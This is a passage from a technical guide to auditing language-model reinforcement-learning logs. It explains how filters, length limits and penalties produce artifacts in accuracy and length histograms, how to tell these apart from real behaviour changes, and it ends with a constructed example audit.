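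Tax brackets have the same shape, since crossing into a higher bracket raises the tax only on income above the threshold. In *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, Saez (2010) looked for bunching in US tax returns at the incomes where the tax rate changes. He found clear bunching at the first such point of the Earned Income Tax Credit, but only among self-employed people, and some at the income where tax first becomes due. He found none at any other point. The absence of a hump therefore doesn't prove that a penalty had no effect.

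In the models that Saez used, the amount of bunching is proportional to how strongly people's incomes respond to tax rates. Economists measure bunching by taking the number of people near the threshold and subtracting the number who would have been there without the tax change. Nobody can observe the second number, so the estimate depends on assumptions about the shape of the underlying distribution.

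For a language model, the auditor can estimate more directly what the response lengths would have been without the penalty by training a second copy from the same starting point without it. Suppose each copy generates 10,000 responses to the same prompts. In the 1,000 tokens up to the threshold, the copy trained without the penalty has 600 responses and the copy trained with it has 840, an excess of 240, or 40%. If the penalised copy also has fewer responses above the threshold, the penalty has probably shortened some that would have exceeded it. Comparing against a checkpoint saved before the penalty began avoids training a second copy, but other effects of training may have changed the model's response lengths since then.

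### Comparing group accuracy with a binomial

With groups of eight, group accuracy has only nine possible values, too few to fit a smooth curve on either side of an edge. *Score manipulation, density continuity and intent‐to‐treat effect for regression discontinuity* mentions a test for whole-number scores that Frandsen published in 2017. But any test that relies on neighbouring values having similar frequencies will work poorly here. At a pass rate of 0.1, for example, groups with one correct response are more than twice as common as groups with two, even without a filter.

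The binomial distribution gives the expected frequencies directly, so the auditor can simulate the log instead:

1. Load a checkpoint from the period in question and generate many responses, such as 128, to each of several hundred training prompts.
2. Estimate how pass rates vary across the prompts.
3. For each simulated group, draw a pass rate from that estimate and then a number of correct responses from the binomial distribution.
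4. Apply the run's filter, and continue until there are as many kept groups as in the log.
5. Repeat the simulation 1,000 times, and find the range that contains 95% of the results for each number of correct responses.

If the logged counts fall within these ranges, the filter is enough to explain the edge.

The second step needs the distribution of true pass rates. Observed rates are more spread out than true ones, because a prompt with a true rate of 0.05 will score somewhat higher or lower by chance. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* corrects for this with the Kiefer–Wolfowitz estimator, a standard statistical method that finds the distribution of true rates that best explains the counts. The study then predicted how far two independently measured sets of hard prompts would overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1. The errors were 0.19 to 0.53 when every prompt was given the same pass rate, and no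 larger than 0.032 with the estimated distribution.

Some edges can be checked without a simulation. If each response to a prompt has probability p of being correct, the chance of exactly one correct response in a group of eight is 8p(1 − p)⁷. This peaks at 39% when p is 1/8, so no mixture of prompts can have a higher expected share of such groups. If far more than 39% of the groups in a large log have exactly one correct response, some groups are missing, provided the model generated the responses independently.

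### Three sources of an edge

An edge in a training log can come from the record, the length limit or the model:

- A filter edge exists only in the filtered record. The model still produces the missing cases, but the program removed them before computing the statistics.
- A limit pile consists of responses that would have continued past the length limit. They appear in the raw responses, but their shared length reflects the setting and not a length at which the model tends to stop.
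- A behaviour change is a shift in what the model writes. It remains when the auditor removes the filter and raises the limit.

A filter or penalty can change a model's behaviour through training. For example, masking cut-off responses before computing the group mean led one model to exceed the length limit more often. A single histogram can also show the effects of several sources, such as a hump below the start of the penalty and a pile at the limit.

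### The checks in order

The checks begin with data that the run may already have saved and end with new evaluations.

| Check | Filter edge | Limit pile | Behaviour change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare raw responses with the kept batch | Disappears in the raw responses | Remains, exactly at the limit | Remains |
| 2. Change G | In group accuracy, moves to 1/G and 1 − 1/G | Stays at the limit | Does not follow 1/G |
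| 3. Regenerate with a longer limit | In length, moves to the new limit | Spreads out beyond the old limit | Lengths stay much the same |
| 4. Look just below the start of the soft penalty | No build-up in the raw responses | No build-up there | Possible build-up, with fewer responses above |
| 5. Test fixed, unfiltered prompts across checkpoints | Absent throughout | Possible even before training | Develops over many updates |

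To compare the kept groups with the raw ones, the auditor can take each number of correct responses and divide the count of kept groups by the count of raw groups. Under dynamic sampling, this share should be zero for groups with no correct responses or all correct responses, and about equal for the rest. If it varies among the rest, something besides the filter for unanimous groups is removing groups. For example, the program may be discarding groups that took too long to generate. If the run saved no raw responses, the auditor can load a checkpoint and generate some with the filters off.

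The auditor can test a different G without another training run by generating 16 responses per prompt from one checkpoint, then applying the filter to the first eight and to all 16. An edge caused by the filter will move from 0.125 to 0.0625, or from 0.875 to 0.9375. A cluster of prompts with true pass rates near 0.125 will stay where it is.

Rounding can also make difficulty labels shift with the number of responses. A rule that calls a prompt hard if its pass rate is at most 0.1 allows one correct response whether there are 10 responses or 19, so with 19 the cutoff is effectively 0.053. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* predicts that two independent sets of labels would agree slightly less with 19 responses per prompt than with 10, even though 19 responses estimate the pass rate better.

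Regenerating responses with a longer limit shows whether they pile up near the old limit because they were cut off or because the model tends to write responses of that length. In the same study, about two-thirds of the original pile disappeared when the limit was made five times as long, because those responses had room to finish. The auditor should also repeat the test at the old limit to see how much the results vary between runs with the same settings.

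Some changes persist when the limit is raised, such as the shorter answers Skywork-OR1-Math-7B learned to write in its 8,000-token stage. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu and colleagues report that the average length fell from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000 in the first 600 steps of a stage with an 8,000-token limit, and stayed low as training continued. A fixed limit can hide how long the longest responses would have been, but it can't make the average fall, so the model's behaviour probably changed here too.

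The bunching estimate described above can test for a build-up of responses just below the length where the soft penalty starts. A hump near 12,288 tokens instead of 16,384 could mean that someone entered the wrong value for *DAPO*'s maximum length. Repeating the estimate at a length where the reward doesn't change, such as 14,000 tokens, shows whether humps of that size also occur by chance.

A fixed set of prompts is necessary because the training set can change during a run. At the start of each training stage, He and colleagues remove the problems that the model always solved in the previous stage. Raw training accuracy can therefore fall at that point without any change in the model. Every checkpoint should also use the same sampling settings. With 200 prompts and 32 responses to each, the difference in accuracy between two checkpoints has a standard error of at most 0.9 percentage points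 from random variation in the responses.

Labels for individual prompts are much noisier than the average. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, measuring the same checkpoint twice, with 32 responses per prompt, produced two sets of hard prompts with an overlap of 0.80. Sets from separately trained models had an overlap of 0.75, so about 81% of the apparent disagreement between models could come from sampling alone. Testing one checkpoint twice gives the auditor a baseline for this noise.

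It also helps to combine all the responses to a prompt before labelling it. A single estimate from all 128 responses gave an overlap of 0.88 between repeated measurements. Splitting the responses into four blocks of 32, and calling a prompt hard only if all four blocks agreed, gave 0.79.

These checks can show that the model changed, but not that a particular filter or penalty caused the change. Showing the cause requires training two copies from the same checkpoint, one with the filter or penalty and one without, and testing both on the same unfiltered prompts. Several runs of each would help rule out chance differences.

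### Restoring the true accuracy

The earlier formula for the accuracy of everything the model wrote also works with counts of groups:

$$\text{true accuracy} = \frac{\text{kept groups} \times \text{their mean accuracy} + \text{all-correct groups}}{\text{all groups}}$$

All-wrong groups add nothing to the numerator but count in the denominator. Here is the calculation for two stages of a run, each with 1,000 sampled groups:

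| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Kept groups | 500 | 400 |
| Mean accuracy of kept groups | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| All-correct groups | 300 | 500 |
| All-wrong groups | 200 | 100 |
| True accuracy | (200 + 300)/1,000 = 0.50 | (160 + 500)/1,000 = 0.66 |

The model's accuracy has risen by 16 percentage points, while the accuracy of the kept batch hasn't changed. The same counts also restore the full histogram of group accuracies, because the filter removed only the bars at 0 and 1.

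If the program saved only the total number of discarded groups, the auditor couldn't tell whether the model had improved, because the early accuracy could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.70 and the later accuracy anywhere from 0.16 to 0.76.

When a refill produces more mixed groups than the batch needs, the calculation should include the surplus groups too. If their accuracy is missing, the mean accuracy of the kept groups is a reasonable substitute, provided the program chose the kept groups at random. If masking has left groups of different sizes, dividing the number of correct raw responses by the total number of raw responses is safer.

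### What the kept batch cannot show

Without the discard counts, the kept groups can be almost useless for estimating the pass rate of a single prompt. Suppose the only record of a prompt is one kept group of eight with one correct response. The probability of that result, given that the group was mixed, is

$$L(p) = \frac{8p(1-p)^7}{1-p^8-(1-p)^8}$$

The maximum-likelihood estimate is the pass rate that makes this probability highest.

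| Pass rate (p) | Probability of one correct response in a kept group |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 |
| 0.125 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 |

The probability that a kept group has exactly one correct response keeps rising towards 1 as the pass rate approaches zero, so the estimated pass rate is zero, even though the model solved the prompt once. Adding more kept groups with one correct response each leaves the estimate at zero. By the same reasoning, a kept group with seven correct responses gives an estimate of 1. A group with two correct responses gives a usable estimate of about 0.21, slightly below the observed 0.25.

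The discard counts solve this problem. A filtered record might show one group for a prompt, with one correct answer in eight attempts. If that was the only group sampled, the estimated pass rate is 1 in 8, or 0.125. If nine other groups of eight were discarded because every answer was wrong, the estimate is 1 in 80, or 0.0125.

A prompt whose groups are always unanimous never appears in the kept batch, so the auditor can't tell from the batch alone whether the model always solved it, never solved it or never saw it. A prompt can be missing for this reason even when its pass rate is not exactly 0 or 1. With eight responses per group, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.01 or 0.99 has a 38% chance of producing only unanimous groups over 12 visits.

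### The minimum record

A run should save the following before applying any filter:

| For each | Save |
|---|---|
| Group | Training step, model version, prompt identifier, group size, number of correct responses, and whether the program kept the group or why it discarded it |
| Response | Length in tokens, whether it finished, whether it was correct, and each part of its reward |
| Change of settings | Step, length limit, start and size of the length penalty, filter rule, group size, sampling temperature and list of prompts in use |

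At 16 bytes per response, the data for a *DAPO* batch of 8,192 responses takes about 130 kilobytes. Ten thousand batches take 1.3 gigabytes, and the discarded responses might double that. The full text takes far more space, but an auditor can check what the model was writing from a small random sample that includes discarded responses. Checkpoints saved at regular intervals can be used to regenerate responses later.

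If even this is too much, the program can log a few totals at each step: the numbers of mixed, all-correct and all-wrong groups, the number of correct responses in the mixed groups, and the number of cut-off responses before filtering. These totals are enough to recover the overall accuracy, but not the pass rates of individual prompts.

### A constructed audit

In this invented example, a model trains on hard mathematics problems with groups of eight responses and no length penalty. At step 201, groups with no correct responses disappear from the logged histogram of group accuracy. Two-thirds of the groups now have exactly one correct response, and the average accuracy jumps from 0.10 to 0.18. The developer wonders whether the model has learned to get at least one answer right on every problem.

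The auditor first calculates that independent responses can't produce exactly one correct answer in much more than 39% of groups, so some groups must be missing. If groups with no correct answers had really fallen below 1%, a model with the same pass rate on every prompt would need a pass rate of at least 0.44. At that rate, about half the groups would have three or four correct responses.

The raw record for the step confirms this. The model generated 1,756 groups, of which 1,000 were mixed, 756 were all wrong and none were all correct. The mixed groups have an average accuracy of 0.176, so the true accuracy is (1,000 × 0.176 + 0)/1,756 = 0.10, the same as before the jump.

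Next, the auditor loads the checkpoint from step 200 and generates 128 responses to each of several hundred prompts. The pass rates are all close to 0.1, so a simulation with that single value is adequate.

| Correct responses in a kept group | Expected out of 1,000 | 95% range | Logged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 672 | 643–701 | 668 |
| 2 | 261 | 234–288 | 265 |
| 3 | 58 | 43–73 | 57 |
| 4 or more | 9 | 3–15 | 10 |

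Every logged count is within its range. When the auditor samples 16 responses per prompt and applies the same filter, the lowest accuracy among the kept groups moves from 0.125 to 0.0625, and about 40% of the kept groups have that accuracy. Regenerating with four times the length limit changes the accuracy by less than a percentage point, so cut-off answers are not the main cause of the all-wrong groups. The check for a build-up below a soft penalty doesn't apply to this run.

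Finally, the auditor tests the checkpoints from steps 190 and 210 on 200 fixed prompts, with 32 responses to each. Their accuracies are 10.0% and 10.4%. This difference is smaller than its standard error of about 0.5 points, so there is no sign that the model improved suddenly. The settings history shows that the developer turned on dynamic sampling at step 201, and the logging code computes its averages after that filter. The developer relabels the old chart as kept-batch accuracy and adds a second curve for the raw responses.
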